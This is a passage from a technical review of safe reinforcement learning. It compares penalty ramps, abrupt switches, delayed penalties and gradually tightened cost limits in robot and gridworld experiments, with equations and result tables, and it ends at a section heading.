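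The aim is to find a safe policy that stays as close as possible to the original. If μ is the original policy and the penalty weight λ is fixed, the solution multiplies the probability of each action by a factor that shrinks with its cost:

$$\pi_\eta(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\mu(a\mid s)\,\exp\big(-\eta\,\lambda\,c(s,a)\big)$$

The symbol ∝ means the results are then rescaled to add up to 1. With several costs, λc stands for their weighted sum. The schedule raises η from 0, where the policy is unchanged, to 1, where the penalty has its full strength. Wu and colleagues raise it linearly, so it equals i/N after step i of N.

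Take a robot with two ways to pick up a bottle. It uses a fast grasp with a cost of 1 in 90% of cases, and a careful grasp with no cost in the other 10%. Let λ be 5. Applying the full penalty at once multiplies the weight of the fast grasp by e⁻⁵, or about 0.0067, and its probability becomes

$$\frac{0.9\times 0.0067}{0.9\times 0.0067+0.1}\approx 0.057$$

With ten equal steps, the first multiplies the weight by e⁻⁰·⁵, or about 0.61, and the probability only falls to 0.845. The later steps continue from there:

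| Steps completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the fast grasp | 0.900 | 0.845 | 0.768 | 0.549 | 0.309 | 0.142 | 0.057 |

Both routes end with a 0.057 probability of the fast grasp, because ten factors of e⁻⁰·⁵ multiply to e⁻⁵. But on the gradual route, the robot still uses the fast grasp about half the time after four steps, while it practises the careful one. Equal steps in η change its behaviour by different amounts. The probability falls by 0.055 in the first step and by 0.124 in the fifth, so a designer who wants even changes would need to raise η more slowly in the middle.

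### How far can each step move the policy?

Wu and colleagues prove a limit on the change at each step. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two policies are identical and grows as their action probabilities differ. If Δη is the increase in η and Δℓ is the gap between the highest and lowest possible weighted cost, then, averaged over the states the old policy visits,

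$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{new}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}\big)\;\le\;\Delta\eta\,\Delta\ell$$

The proof uses the fact that each new policy minimises the sum of its divergence from the old policy and Δη times its expected weighted cost. Keeping the old policy would give a divergence of 0, so the new policy's divergence can be no larger than Δη times the reduction in expected weighted cost. That reduction is at most Δℓ, so the divergence is at most Δη times Δℓ.

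For the two grasps, Δℓ is 5, so the limit on divergence is 5 for the abrupt switch and 0.5 for each of the ramp's ten steps. The ten limits also add up to 5, so the theorem guarantees smaller steps but not a shorter path overall. The actual divergences are far smaller than these limits, at about 1.96 for the switch and at most 0.03 for any step of the ramp.

A more serious weakness is that the proof averages only over states the old policy visited. A policy fails when it reaches new states, but the proof does not cover them. The theorem also states that expected cost never rises from one step to the next, but the proof shows this only for the old policy's states. Small steps reduce the difference between the states the old and new policies visit, which is a good but informal reason to take them.

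With unlimited data and a large enough network, the ramp and the switch would both reach the same ideal policy, as they do in the two-grasp example. Any difference in practice must therefore arise during training. The robot approaches the ideal policy in rounds. In each round it collects a few hundred trial runs, adjusts its network towards the target, and uses the adjusted network to collect the next batch. If a half-trained network leads the robot into unfamiliar states, the next batch of data comes from those states, and the problem gets worse with each round.

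### What happened without the ramp

Wu and colleagues tested PACT on seven simulated two-armed tasks, such as handing over an apple or pouring from a bottle into a cup. A run counts as safe if the robot never pokes an object, drops one or lets one topple. Both measures rose for all four of the original policies they tried:

| Original policy | Success before | Success after | Safe runs before | Safe runs after |
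|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 45% | 73% | 41% | 65% |
| 3D Diffusion Policy | 27% | 43% | 32% | 41% |
| RDT-1B | 56% | 79% | 36% | 62% |
| π0.5 | 56% | 81% | 37% | 62% |

Safety penalties rarely improve task success this much. Here, some of the costs overlap with the task. Successful pouring requires the mouth of the bottle to be above the cup, and one of the costs penalises misalignment between the two. Such gains are unlikely where safety and the task conflict, as with a speed limit for a running robot.

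An ablation on two tasks removed the linear schedule, so the robot trained towards the full-strength target from the start of the safety phase. The original policy picked up two bottles in 67% of runs and handed over an apple in 63%. Training with the schedule raised these rates to 96% and 81%, but without it, success fell during training to near zero on both tasks.

PACT has no task reward during safety training, so this is a harsh test of the abrupt switch. A robot that has stopped grasping bottles may still have a low cost, and there is no task reward that would fall and reveal the failure to the algorithm. The full-strength target includes the original policy's own predictions, which should move the robot back towards its old behaviour, but those predictions are probably unreliable in states the original policy never learned to handle. Wu and colleagues call the collapse irreversible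 for this reason. The result does not carry over directly to agents that keep their task reward, and in some tests with such agents an abrupt switch did little harm.

The gradual and direct versions differ in both the strength of the penalty and the policy used to build the target. At each step, the gradual version builds its target on the policy from the previous step, while the direct version always uses the original policy. The ablation doesn't isolate how much each difference contributed.

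Training can still fail with a gradual ramp if the penalty is too large. When Wu and colleagues made the penalty weights 5 or 10 times larger, the policy collapsed on most tasks. This may be because multiplying λ by ten also multiplies Δℓ by ten, so the schedule would need ten times as many steps to keep the same bound on each one. With weights a tenth of the usual size, training was stable but safety improved little.

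A ramp isn't the only way to avoid collapse. In the same experiments, PPO, which limits the size of its updates, trained on the same costs, apparently without a ramp, and kept its skill on all four tasks compared. Its success at picking up two bottles rose from 67% to 71%, but its share of safe runs on that task only went from 36% to 37%, while PACT reached 89%. Three other algorithms that also trained on the robot's own runs lost most or all of their success, even with extra measures to stabilise them. Limiting each change in the policy seems to preserve the skill, and PACT combined such a limit with a much larger gain in safety.

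### Safety can be forgotten too

The same kind of loss can happen in reverse. If an agent that has learned to act safely later needs to learn a new task or adapt to a damaged body, the new training can overwrite its safe behavior.

*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) shows this in Frozen Lake, a small gridworld where the agent has to reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice. The agent first learned one layout perfectly, then trained on another with the holes in different places. After this second phase with ordinary PPO, the share of safe episodes in the first layout had fallen from 100% to 10%, averaged over ten runs. The agent's input included which layout it was in, so it could in principle have learned to act differently in each.

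The damage to the policy was small by another measure, since the agent still chose a safe action in 88% of the squares next to a hole. But one wrong choice on its usual path is enough to end an episode, so nearly every run can fail even when the average over states looks good.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a standard remedy for forgetting, penalises changes to the network weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. With EWC, 60% of episodes in the first layout remained safe. Anisimov and colleagues instead compute a region of weights within which every policy is provably safe in the first layout, and move the network back into it after each update. This kept all episodes safe, and the agent still mastered the second layout. The method needs a complete list of the dangerous states and the safe actions in each, which is feasible to write for a small gridworld but hard for most robots.

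In Frozen Lake, the holes moved, so training on the new layout gave the agent no reason to avoid the old ones. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez et al., 2026) kept the safety rule the same throughout. A simulated robot arm learned to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then went through all three again. A coffee mug stood between the arm and its goal, and the cost at each step was the angle of the mug's tilt.

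Violations by CPO, the constrained algorithm, spiked when the task changed from the tap to the button, and spiked again when the button task returned later. The first spike might only mean that the arm had never learned to avoid the mug while reaching for a button, but by the second it had already trained on that task. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO forgot its safe behaviour when the reward changed. The constraint was active throughout, so keeping a safety term switched on did not prevent temporary lapses.

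The paper's own method, Safe EWC, protects important weights and applies a fixed penalty of 5 times the cost. It avoided the spikes but completed only 14% of its tasks, against 85% for CPO. The penalty seems to be the main cause, since EWC without it succeeded 88% of the time, and a mug lying on its side reduced the reward by 450 per step. This resembles the inaction that a heavy penalty causes in an agent still learning the task. On an easier problem, where a simulated runner had to stay below a speed limit while losing and regaining its legs, Safe EWC had a lower total cost than CPO (393 against 496) and a slightly higher reward. These differences are tentative because each method had only five runs and the results varied widely between runs.

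Protecting old weights did not by itself keep the agents safe. Coursey and colleagues also tried a version of EWC that had no penalty and gave more protection to weights associated with low-cost behaviour. Its total cost on the speed-limit problem was 6,294, only slightly below the 6,423 for ordinary EWC. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving robots, recommends testing safety after every update under both the old and the new conditions. It also describes Safe Continual Domain Adaptation, which combines a constrained algorithm with protection of important weights. In robot experiments with this method, forgetting decreased and average costs stayed under control in the conditions tested.

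## Does ramping the penalty weight beat switching it on, when both are tested?

In the most direct comparison so far, Freitag and colleagues found that agents ended up about equally good whether the penalty rose gradually or came on in a single step. Waiting to add the penalty until the agent had learned the task mattered much more. These agents kept earning the task reward after the penalty began, unlike the robots in PACT, which lost their skills when trained without a ramp.

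### Task first, then behaviour

Freitag and colleagues start with w at 0, so the agent trains only on the base reward, which covers the task and any bonuses for partial progress. Once a trigger fires, the weight w on the auxiliary terms rises towards its target:

$$w_t=\alpha(\Delta t)\,w_{\text{target}}$$

Here Δt is the number of steps since the trigger, and α goes from 0 to 1. An instant switch sets α to 1 immediately. A linear ramp over K steps uses α = Δt/K. A cosine ramp starts and ends more gently, with α = (1 − cos(πΔt/K))/2. For a target of w = 0.5, the equivalent penalty weight λ = w/(1 − w) takes these values:

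| Share of the ramp completed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ on a linear ramp | 0 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1 |
| λ on a cosine ramp | 0 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.74 | 1 |

Both ramps leave two thirds of the rise in λ to their second half.

The three progress-based triggers define mastery differently. The policy-loss trigger fires when the critic has valued the policy's actions at more than 50 for 20,000 steps. With rewards of at most 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the highest possible value is 100, so this threshold corresponds to roughly half of perfect performance if the critic is accurate. The reward trigger uses about the same threshold but measures reward directly, firing when the average task reward over the last 1,000 steps reaches 0.5.

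Both thresholds need retuning when the reward scale changes, but the plateau rule doesn't, which is why Freitag and colleagues use it for their main results. The rule fits its trend line with a method that limits the influence of outliers, so a few lucky episodes have little effect on the slope. However, learning can also stall at a poor policy, and 1.5 times the reward of random actions is an easy minimum to meet.

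Storing the two rewards separately matters more for a ramp than for a switch. Suppose a step from early in training earned a task reward of 0.8 and an auxiliary reward of −0.6. The algorithm counts that step as 0.8 while w is 0, as 0.45 when w reaches 0.25, and as 0.1 when w reaches 0.5. On a ramp, the correct reward for every stored step keeps changing. If the algorithm couldn't recompute these rewards, it would have to discard its stored experience each time w rose to avoid training on outdated ones.

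### How much does waiting help?

Freitag and colleagues compared their method with SAC and TD3 trained on the full reward from the start. They penalised large actions in 12 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which simulates small bodies such as a two-legged walker and a finger that spins an object. In four robot-arm tasks from ManiSkill3, they penalised jerk, effort and abrupt changes of command. They also trained a mobile robot to reach a goal among obstacles, with reward terms for accelerating gently and staying near a reference speed and a planned path.

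| Test | Measure | Full reward from the start | Task first, then a 200,000-step ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control, w = 0.5 | Task reward | 0.419 | 0.594 |
| Mobile robot, average over three weights | Success rate | 52.4% | 65.8% |
| ManiSkill3, w = 0.25 | Success rate | 62.1% | 97.6% |

Total reward on the DeepMind tasks rose much less, from 0.637 to 0.690, because an agent can collect a fair amount of it by keeping its actions small. On finger-spin, agents trained on the full reward never learned the task, yet their total reward was about 0.45. Total reward was 0.77 with TD3 and 0.83 with SAC for the agents that learned the task first. Comparing only total reward would hide much of what the delay achieves.

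The method didn't help on every task. Total reward fell slightly on finger-turn-easy with both algorithms, and it fell from 0.51 to 0.38 on fish-swim with TD3, though results varied widely between runs. On the mobile robot, TD3 with the curriculum succeeded at least as often as plain TD3 but had a slightly lower total reward, largely because plain TD3 took smaller actions.

At w = 0.75 on ManiSkill3, success fell to nearly 0% for both approaches. The curriculum agents had presumably mastered the tasks before their ramp began, since they succeeded almost every time at w = 0.25. Ramping therefore did not preserve the skill at the higher weight. Barely moving may be the best policy at that weight, in which case no schedule could help.

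These results concern smoothness and effort more than safety, and they don't involve moral or social norms. A collision penalty was the obvious safety penalty for the mobile robot, but Freitag and colleagues left it out because they had found that it mainly hindered exploration and did not produce better final policies. A collision still ended the episode, so the robot lost its chance of the goal reward. Their method could be used to test whether a collision penalty would help if it were added late, but the reported experiments do not include that test.

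### The direct comparison

Freitag and colleagues compared the instant switch with linear and cosine ramps of 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 steps on five of the tasks, using both algorithms and a target of w = 0.5. Performance was largely similar across the schedules, but longer ramps tended to do slightly better, so they used the 200,000-step linear ramp for their main results.

They had expected an abrupt change to shift the critic's values and possibly destabilise the policy. They attribute the small difference to the task reward being part of the full reward, which means the old and new objectives favour some of the same behaviour. For example, both reward a robot for walking, even though the new one also requires it to walk smoothly.

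However, the comparison covers only the end of training, because the scores are averages over the last 50,000 steps of runs that mostly lasted 2 million. An agent that forgot its task for 200,000 steps after the switch and then relearned it would score as well as one that never forgot it. So the result shows that ramps and switches lead to similar final policies, but it doesn't rule out a temporary collapse. A collapse may not matter in a simulator, but it could mean hundreds of thousands of steps of bad driving on a real robot.

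Three random seeds per setting are also too few to distinguish a small advantage from chance. The experiment tested only one target weight, and a ramp might matter more under a heavier penalty, where the best policy under the full penalty differs more from the one the agent has already learned.

### When should the penalty start?

The starting time made a clearer difference. Freitag and colleagues compared the three triggers with the three fixed starts, using SAC and a 100,000-step linear ramp. Only the earliest fixed start, at 250,000 steps, did clearly worse than the rest, and even that beat training on the full reward throughout. The agent seems to need enough time to learn the task first, after which the exact starting time hardly matters.

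The two threshold triggers had the highest task rewards in this test, but the result is misleading because the agents never reached the thresholds on fish-swim, so the penalty never switched on. Agents that train without a penalty would be expected to earn more task reward. Reports on triggers like these should therefore include how often they fired.

A fixed start time for the penalty that suits one task can be far too early or too late for another. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* describes an earlier version of the method. At the highest penalty weight, its policy-loss trigger fired after about 82,000 steps on cartpole-balance, where the agent keeps a pole upright. On finger-turn-hard, it fired in only half the runs, after about 1.2 million steps.

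That paper also tried fixed starts at an eighth, a third and half of the training time. Start time made little difference on cartpole-swingup, but on walker-run the automatic trigger's timing worked better. On the mobile robot, SAC switched after about 477,000 steps and TD3 after about 170,000, and SAC reached higher success rates. The later switch may have helped, but the two algorithms differ in too many other ways to tell.

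### What an abrupt switch achieved on its own

The 2024 version had no ramp. It trained on the task reward and then added the full penalty at once, using the sum

$$r=r_b+w_c\,r_c$$

so that w_c is simply the penalty weight λ and the task term keeps its full size. It still produced large gains. With SAC and w_c = 1, the average episode reward on finger-spin was −118 when the agent trained on everything from the start and 630 when the penalty came later. On walker-run it rose from −103 to 196. These are gains from the delay alone, since the rise itself took no time.

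The curriculum's benefit grew with the penalty weight and depended on how much the penalty conflicted with the task. Balancing a pole requires small movements anyway, so penalising large ones changed little. SAC scored 911 without the curriculum and 914 with it. The curriculum also made no difference on tasks the agent could not learn even without a penalty.

Some agents that succeeded in the first phase got worse after the switch to the second. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* lists this among its limitations and suggests looking for more stable transitions. On cartpole-swingup, some agents temporarily unlearned the task altogether, but this happened well after the switch, so the researchers doubt that the curriculum caused it.

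Both papers reset parts of the agent when the penalty was introduced, to test what carries over from the first phase. In the 2024 version, reinitializing TD3's networks reduced performance substantially, while clearing its replay buffer had little effect, so the gain came mainly from the networks trained in the first phase. In the 2026 version, SAC with reinitialized networks was briefly unstable but reached a similar final result.

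The schedule could explain this difference. After an abrupt switch, a fresh network has to learn the task under the full penalty, much as if the penalty had been there from the start. A 200,000-step ramp gives it time to relearn the task while the penalty is still small. If this explanation is right, a ramp is most useful for an agent that has lost its skill or never fully acquired it. The evidence is weak, because the two tests also used different algorithms and mostly different tasks, and the later one had only two seeds.

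### Penalty ramps in walking robots

Researchers who train legged robots ramped their penalties well before anyone compared ramps with switches. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, trained controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing about 32 kilograms. Low penalties on joint torque and speed gave unnatural movement, and high ones taught the robot to stand still. They solved this by multiplying the penalties by a factor k that grows with each training iteration j:

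$$k_{j+1}=k_j^{\,0.997},\qquad k_0=0.3 \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad k_j=0.3^{\,0.997^{\,j}}$$

The factor is 0.41 after 100 iterations, 0.76 after 500 and 0.94 after 1,000. It climbs fairly steadily at first, then levels off as it approaches 1, unlike λ under a linear rise in w. The task terms, such as matching the commanded speed, keep their full weight throughout.

This ramp starts at 30% of the full penalty, so the robot never trains without one. Hwangbo and colleagues advise choosing the starting value by watching the first hundred iterations and lowering it if the robot tends to stand still. The factor then rises with the iteration count, regardless of the robot's skill. Hwangbo's group suspects that many other rules with the same general shape would work about as well, which fits the small differences Freitag's group found later.

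The real ANYmal ran at 1.5 metres per second with the resulting controller, beating its previous record of 1.2. But the experiments compare the controller with older ones and with versions trained on cruder motor models, so they don't isolate the effect of the ramp. The same factor that raised the penalty also increased the random disturbances in the simulator, so early in training the robot had an easier environment as well as a lighter penalty.

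Other robotics projects tie the penalty to the robot's success. In *GeCCo* (2025), which trains legged robots to walk and to manipulate objects, the penalty scale starts at 0 and grows with the curriculum level. The robot moves up a level if it completes at least ten stages of the task in an episode, and down if it completes fewer than five. The penalty can therefore fall again when the robot struggles, which a fixed ramp does not allow. After a certain level, *GeCCo* also penalizes fast foot movements, so it combines a ramp with a late switch.

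Leyendecker and colleagues (2022) applied a similar approach to robotic assembly, according to Freitag and colleagues. Agents trained directly on the full reward got stuck in poor solutions and were very sensitive to the individual reward weights. Raising the constraint weights as the agent became more successful produced a working policy.

### A test that separates the penalty from everything else

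Curricula for robots usually change several things at once. In *Investigating The Influence Of Curriculum Learning On Quadrupedal Parkour*, Magnus, Arenz and Bohlinger tested some of these changes separately on a simulated four-legged robot learning to climb onto boxes. A level between 0 and 1 set the box height, from 2 to 45 centimetres. The level rose or fell by 1/200 after an episode, depending on how well the robot did.

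In some runs, the level also scaled the penalties for undesirable movement, starting from zero. In others, it scaled domain randomisation, which randomly varies things like friction and motor strength to prepare a policy for the real world. Anything the level did not scale was at full strength throughout.

| What rose along with the box height | Final level | Corresponding maximum box height |
|---|---|---|
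| Nothing else | 0.71 | 33 cm |
| Penalties | 0.69 | 32 cm |
| Randomisation | 0.86 | 39 cm |
| Penalties and randomisation | 0.93 | 42 cm |

Ramping only the penalties made the robot learn faster at the start but didn't help it climb higher boxes in the end, even though it had an advantage. At level 0.69, it faced only 69% of the penalties that the robot in the first row faced. Ramping the penalties raised the final level only when randomisation was ramped too, and then by 0.07. That gap might have narrowed with more training, because the robot with both ramps levelled off after about 1.35 billion steps, while the one with only the randomisation ramp was apparently still improving when training stopped at 3 billion.

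The main benefit of the penalty ramp was faster early learning, which Magnus and colleagues attribute to the robot's freedom to explore without heavy penalties. But they compared the ramp with a full penalty from the first step, and an abrupt switch to the full penalty after the early phase would have given the robot the same freedom.

### Helping the learner instead of lowering the penalty

A designer can also keep the penalty at full strength and make the task easier. In *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion*, Yu, Turk and Liu (2018) wanted animated characters to walk without wasting energy. With a strong energy penalty from the start, the characters typically learned to stand still or to fall over slowly.

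When Yu and colleagues cut the weight of this penalty from 0.4 to 0.1, a two-legged character learned to walk, but its movements were jerky and its average effort, measured by the size of its joint torques, was 5.96. They then trained with the weight at 0.4 and supported the character at the pelvis with two virtual forces, one that kept it from tipping sideways and one that pushed it forward. Both forces faded out during training, and the character learned to walk alone with an average effort of 2.98. Adding a term that encouraged symmetrical movement lowered this to 2.01, but the run that scored 5.96 didn't use that term, so 2.98 is the fairer comparison.

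The support helps a novice meet the break-even condition by raising its chance of success rather than lowering the penalty, so moving is worthwhile even under a heavy penalty. The experiment doesn't show that this is better than a ramp, because the weight in the low-penalty run stayed at 0.1 to the end and the character never had to adapt its walk to the full penalty.

The support needed its own mastery rule, which weakened it only when the character could stay upright for six seconds and earned at least 70% of the return it had earned with full support. The second requirement was necessary because a character could meet the first by standing still. Yu and colleagues also tried a more adaptive rule that searched for the largest reduction in support the character could handle. Both rules worked, but the adaptive one needed about twice as much data.

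One of their failed attempts shows how a gradual schedule can go wrong. They put a wall on each side of the character and moved the walls apart over time. The character learned to lean on a wall, and each stage rewarded it for leaning slightly further, until it fell. A penalty ramp could have a similar problem if the best policy under a small penalty is a poor starting point for learning the best policy under a large one.

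### A curriculum that did not help

Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2024), in *Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found no particular advantage in adding reward terms in stages. They trained PPO to drive a simulated truck 2.2 kilometres along a highway, using rewards in euros. The first stage subtracted 1,000 euros for a collision, a near collision or leaving the road, and the driver's wage for every second. The second stage also subtracted the cost of electricity, and the third added 2.78 euros for reaching the destination.

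Pathare and colleagues trained one agent by adding each new term abruptly, the first after 700,000 steps and the second after another 500,000. They trained a second agent on all the terms from the start, for the same total of 1.7 million steps. They ran the experiment once with the plain costs and once with wage and electricity costs divided by the distance the truck had just covered.

| | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | All terms from the start |
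|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain costs: success rate | 44.8% | 10.35% | 7.15% | 2.5% |
| Plain costs: speed (m/s) | 11.38 | 3.80 | 2.99 | 2.14 |
| Costs by distance: success rate | 57.45% | 49.15% | 73.5% | 73.25% |
| Costs by distance: speed (m/s) | 12.27 | 10.38 | 14.18 | 14.42 |

With plain costs, the truck slowed to a third of its speed after the electricity cost was added, and mostly ran out of time before arriving. This looks like task collapse after an abrupt switch, and Pathare and colleagues attribute it to the new cost, which favours slow driving. But the penalty for crashing or leaving the road may also have slowed the truck. The share of trips that ended that way fell from 13.45% to 8.8%. At 1,000 euros each, that saved about 46 euros per trip, while wages and electricity together rose by only about 1.45 euros. There was therefore a strong incentive to slow down even without the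 electricity cost, and more training on the first stage alone might have had the same effect.

A different run shows that these slow trucks had missed a far better policy under the plain costs, whichever way they were trained. When Pathare and colleagues multiplied the payment for arrival by 36, the truck reached its destination in 98.8% of trips and crashed or left the road in 0.8%. With the original payment, a truck that drove like this would lose about 9 euros per trip, compared with about 102 for the truck trained in stages and about 69 for the one trained on everything at once. These estimates ignore discounting and near collisions.

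The balance between the terms mattered far more than the order in which they were introduced. Dividing the costs by distance removed most of the problem, and the curriculum then made almost no difference, with success rates of 73.5% against 73.25%, each averaged over five trained models.

The experiment is a weak test of adding penalties late, because its order is nearly the opposite of Freitag's. The crash penalties applied from the first step, and the reward for arriving was added last. Until then, the only incentive to reach the destination was to stop incurring driver costs. The result is evidence against the idea that any staged reward helps, but we can learn little from it about a schedule that teaches the task first.

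### Why was the switch mild here and ruinous in PACT?

The most likely reason for the contrast with PACT is that Freitag's agents kept their task reward after the switch. If one of them starts to fail at its task, its reward falls and the next updates can correct the mistake. The robots in PACT had no such signal during safety training. This explanation is an inference, because researchers have not yet tested an abrupt switch on the same robot with and without its task reward.

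One of Freitag and colleagues' own experiments supports this. The mobile robot normally received its full reward of 10 for reaching the goal, whatever the value of w. When they made this reward part of the base reward, a weight of w = 0.5 cut it to 5. SAC then learned the task less well, and a policy that ignored the goal and optimised only the auxiliary terms became the better choice, because those terms can give a small reward at every step while the goal reward is given once. A task reward therefore protects a skill only if it remains large enough relative to the terms added later.

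Old experience may also help. Freitag's agents store their last million steps. If the penalty arrives at step 500,000, all the experience from the first phase stays available until step 1,000,000, and the last of it is gone by step 1,500,000. Until then, the agent keeps training on successful attempts from that phase, with their rewards adjusted to the new weight. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found this kind of protection in a simulated car that learned several kinds of parking in turn. PPO, which discards old experience, lost its earlier skill when the task changed, while SAC kept it as long as enough old examples remained in storage.

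This second explanation has weaker support, because the parking tasks replaced one another, while Freitag's agents kept the same task throughout. Clearing the agent's stored experience at the switch had little effect in the 2024 version. In the 2026 version, it made training less stable but final performance was similar, though the slow ramp gave the agent time to collect new experience under a light penalty.

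## Does it help to start with a loose limit and tighten it?

Starting with a loose limit and tightening it usually helps, compared with enforcing the strict limit from the start. In most published tests, agents that began with a loose cost limit earned higher returns at about the same final cost. But they incurred more cost during training, and some never became safe. None of the robot studies tested whether the tightening has to be gradual, so a sudden drop from the loose limit to the strict one might work just as well.

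### Learning to cross a river

Shperberg and colleagues explain CLiC with the example of rescue workers who can survive only three minutes in freezing water. The workers could first practise in warmer water, where they have 15 minutes, and then under shorter and shorter time limits until they can finish a rescue in three.

An agent in RiverGrid, a small gridworld, has a similar problem. In one layout it has to cross at least five squares of river to reach its goal, and the limit is five, so only a straight crossing stays within it. An agent that wanders into the river early in training will nearly always exceed the limit. CPO and PPO with a Lagrange multiplier (PPO-Lagrangian) both learned to stay on the starting square when trained under that limit, but both learned to cross with any of CLiC's preset schedules.

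A preset schedule depends only on p, the share of training completed. The limit starts at d_train, the loosest value, and ends at d_deploy, the limit the agent must meet in use:

$$d(p)=d_{\text{deploy}}+u(p)\,\big(d_{\text{train}}-d_{\text{deploy}}\big)$$

The factor u falls from 1 to 0. It equals 1 − p on the linear schedule, cos(πp/2) on the cosine schedule and (e⁻ᵖ − e⁻¹)/(1 − e⁻¹) on the exponential one. For a limit that goes from 100 to 25, the schedules give:

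| Share of training completed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 100 | 74 | 53 | 37 | 25 | 56 |
| Linear | 100 | 81 | 63 | 44 | 25 | 63 |
| Cosine | 100 | 94 | 78 | 54 | 25 | 73 |

The last column is the average cost per episode that each schedule allows during training. Even the strictest of the three allows more than twice the final limit.

The formulas need a finite starting value. If training has no limit at first, the designer can run the agent for a few episodes and use the costs it incurs as d_train.

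For CPO, Shperberg and colleagues also derive a bound on the total cost of training, so that a designer with a fixed budget for violations could work out how loose the start may be. On a linear schedule, the bound is the number of episodes times the average of the two limits, plus an allowance for CPO's errors. The allowance for each episode is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

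Here δ is the largest policy change CPO allows per update, and ε measures how much the new policy's actions can change future cost in the worst state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the allowance is 1,400 times ε. If ε is 0.1, the allowance is 140 per episode, so the bound is of little practical use for a limit of 25.

### A limit that waits for the agent

CLiC's dynamic schedule compares the agent's average return and cost over the last W episodes with the averages over the W episodes before. If both have changed by less than 10%, the agent has settled. The next step depends on its average cost, C. If C is within the current limit, the new limit is

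$$d_{\text{new}}=\max\Big(d_{\text{deploy}},\;C-\frac{C-d_{\text{deploy}}}{B-b}\Big)$$

where B − b is the number of training episodes left. An agent that costs 60 per episode under a limit of 90 therefore gets a new limit just below 60, and wastes no time under limits it already meets. If the agent has settled at a cost above the limit, the algorithm adds noise to its actions to push it out of its habits.

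The later cuts are very small. Suppose W is 100, training lasts 9,500 episodes, and the agent's cost falls only as fast as the limit does. The cuts would then close only about 5% of the gap, and the rest of the tightening would come all at once when the deployment phase began. In practice, the limit can fall faster because the agent's cost sometimes drops well below it.

### Results with the Car robot

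In a first test in 2023, Shperberg and colleagues combined CLiC with CPO on one Safety Gym task. The Car robot had to press a highlighted button without touching the wrong button, entering hazards or hitting objects. It trained for 10 million steps, and the full limit applied for the last 500,000. Every schedule led to a higher return than using CPO with the full limit throughout, at a similar final cost, and the dynamic schedule did best.

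The full paper of 2024 added two tasks, pushing a box and driving to a goal, and a second algorithm, PPO-Lagrangian. All three tasks used Safety Gym's harder level, and Shperberg and colleagues ran each combination with five seeds. They report the gains in return as ranges across the three tasks:

| Schedule | Gain over PPO-Lagrangian | Gain over CPO | Extra cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
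| Exponential | 10% to 300% | 3% to 30% | Lowest |
| Linear | 20% to 600% | 5% to 60% | Second lowest of the preset schedules |
| Cosine | 20% to 400% | 10% to 40% | Highest |
| Dynamic | 40% to 900% | 15% to 80% | Similar to linear |

The largest percentages probably reflect PPO-Lagrangian's low returns in Safety Gym, since tripling a small return is easier than tripling a large one.

The preset schedules rank in the same order by extra training cost as by average limit in the earlier table. Looser schedules did not reliably bring higher return. The cosine schedule was the loosest but had the highest return among the preset schedules on only one task, while the linear schedule had the highest on the other two. The dynamic schedule had the highest return of all on every task, with roughly the same training cost as the linear one.

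PPO-Lagrangian met the final limit with and without CLiC. CPO often exceeded it in both cases, so the curriculum did not fix CPO's poor enforcement of its limits.

### What preset schedules get wrong

According to Shperberg and colleagues, preset schedules have two weaknesses besides keeping the limit too far above the agent's actual cost. The limit keeps moving regardless of the agent's return, so the agent may never have time to learn a stable policy. The agent may also settle on a policy that still breaks the limit at the end.

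This happened in a second RiverGrid layout, where the agent may enter at most one river square but can take a detour round the water. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian both found the detour when they trained under the strict limit from the start. With each of the three preset schedules, both ended up with a policy that broke the limit, probably because a loose limit rewards crossing the river and no series of small changes turns a good crossing into a good detour. With the dynamic schedule, both algorithms found the detour.

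The two layouts suggest that a loose start helps when the agent can reach the safe policy by refining what it learned under the loose limit, as in the first layout, but not when it has to abandon what it learned, as in the second.

### Tightening the limit slows the rise of the penalty

Yang (2023), in *Exploring Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Decision Making*, a master's thesis, applies a similar curriculum to PPO-Lagrangian and points out where the limit acts. A Lagrangian method minimises over the policy, and maximises over λ, the quantity

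$$L=-J_R(\pi)+\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

When the algorithm updates the policy, λ is fixed, so λd is a constant and has no effect on the gradient. The limit matters only when the algorithm updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\beta\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

where β sets the size of the update. Take a robot with a cost of 80. With a limit of 25, λ rises by 55β at each update. With a limit of 75, it rises by only 5β. With a limit of 100, it falls, or stays at 0 if it is already there.

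For a Lagrangian method, gradually tightening the limit d indirectly schedules the penalty weight λ. While the limit is above the agent's cost, λ does not rise, so the penalty effectively starts late. Once the limit drops below the cost, λ rises at a rate that depends on the gap between them. Unlike a planned ramp, this increase slows when the agent becomes safer.

It follows that an abrupt cut in the limit does not cause an abrupt jump in λ. If the limit drops from 100 to 25 while the robot's cost is 80, λ goes up by 55β, then by about as much again, until the cost responds. With a small β, the multiplier turns the sudden cut into a ramp. (A large β brings its own problem, oscillation.)

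### The self-paced rule

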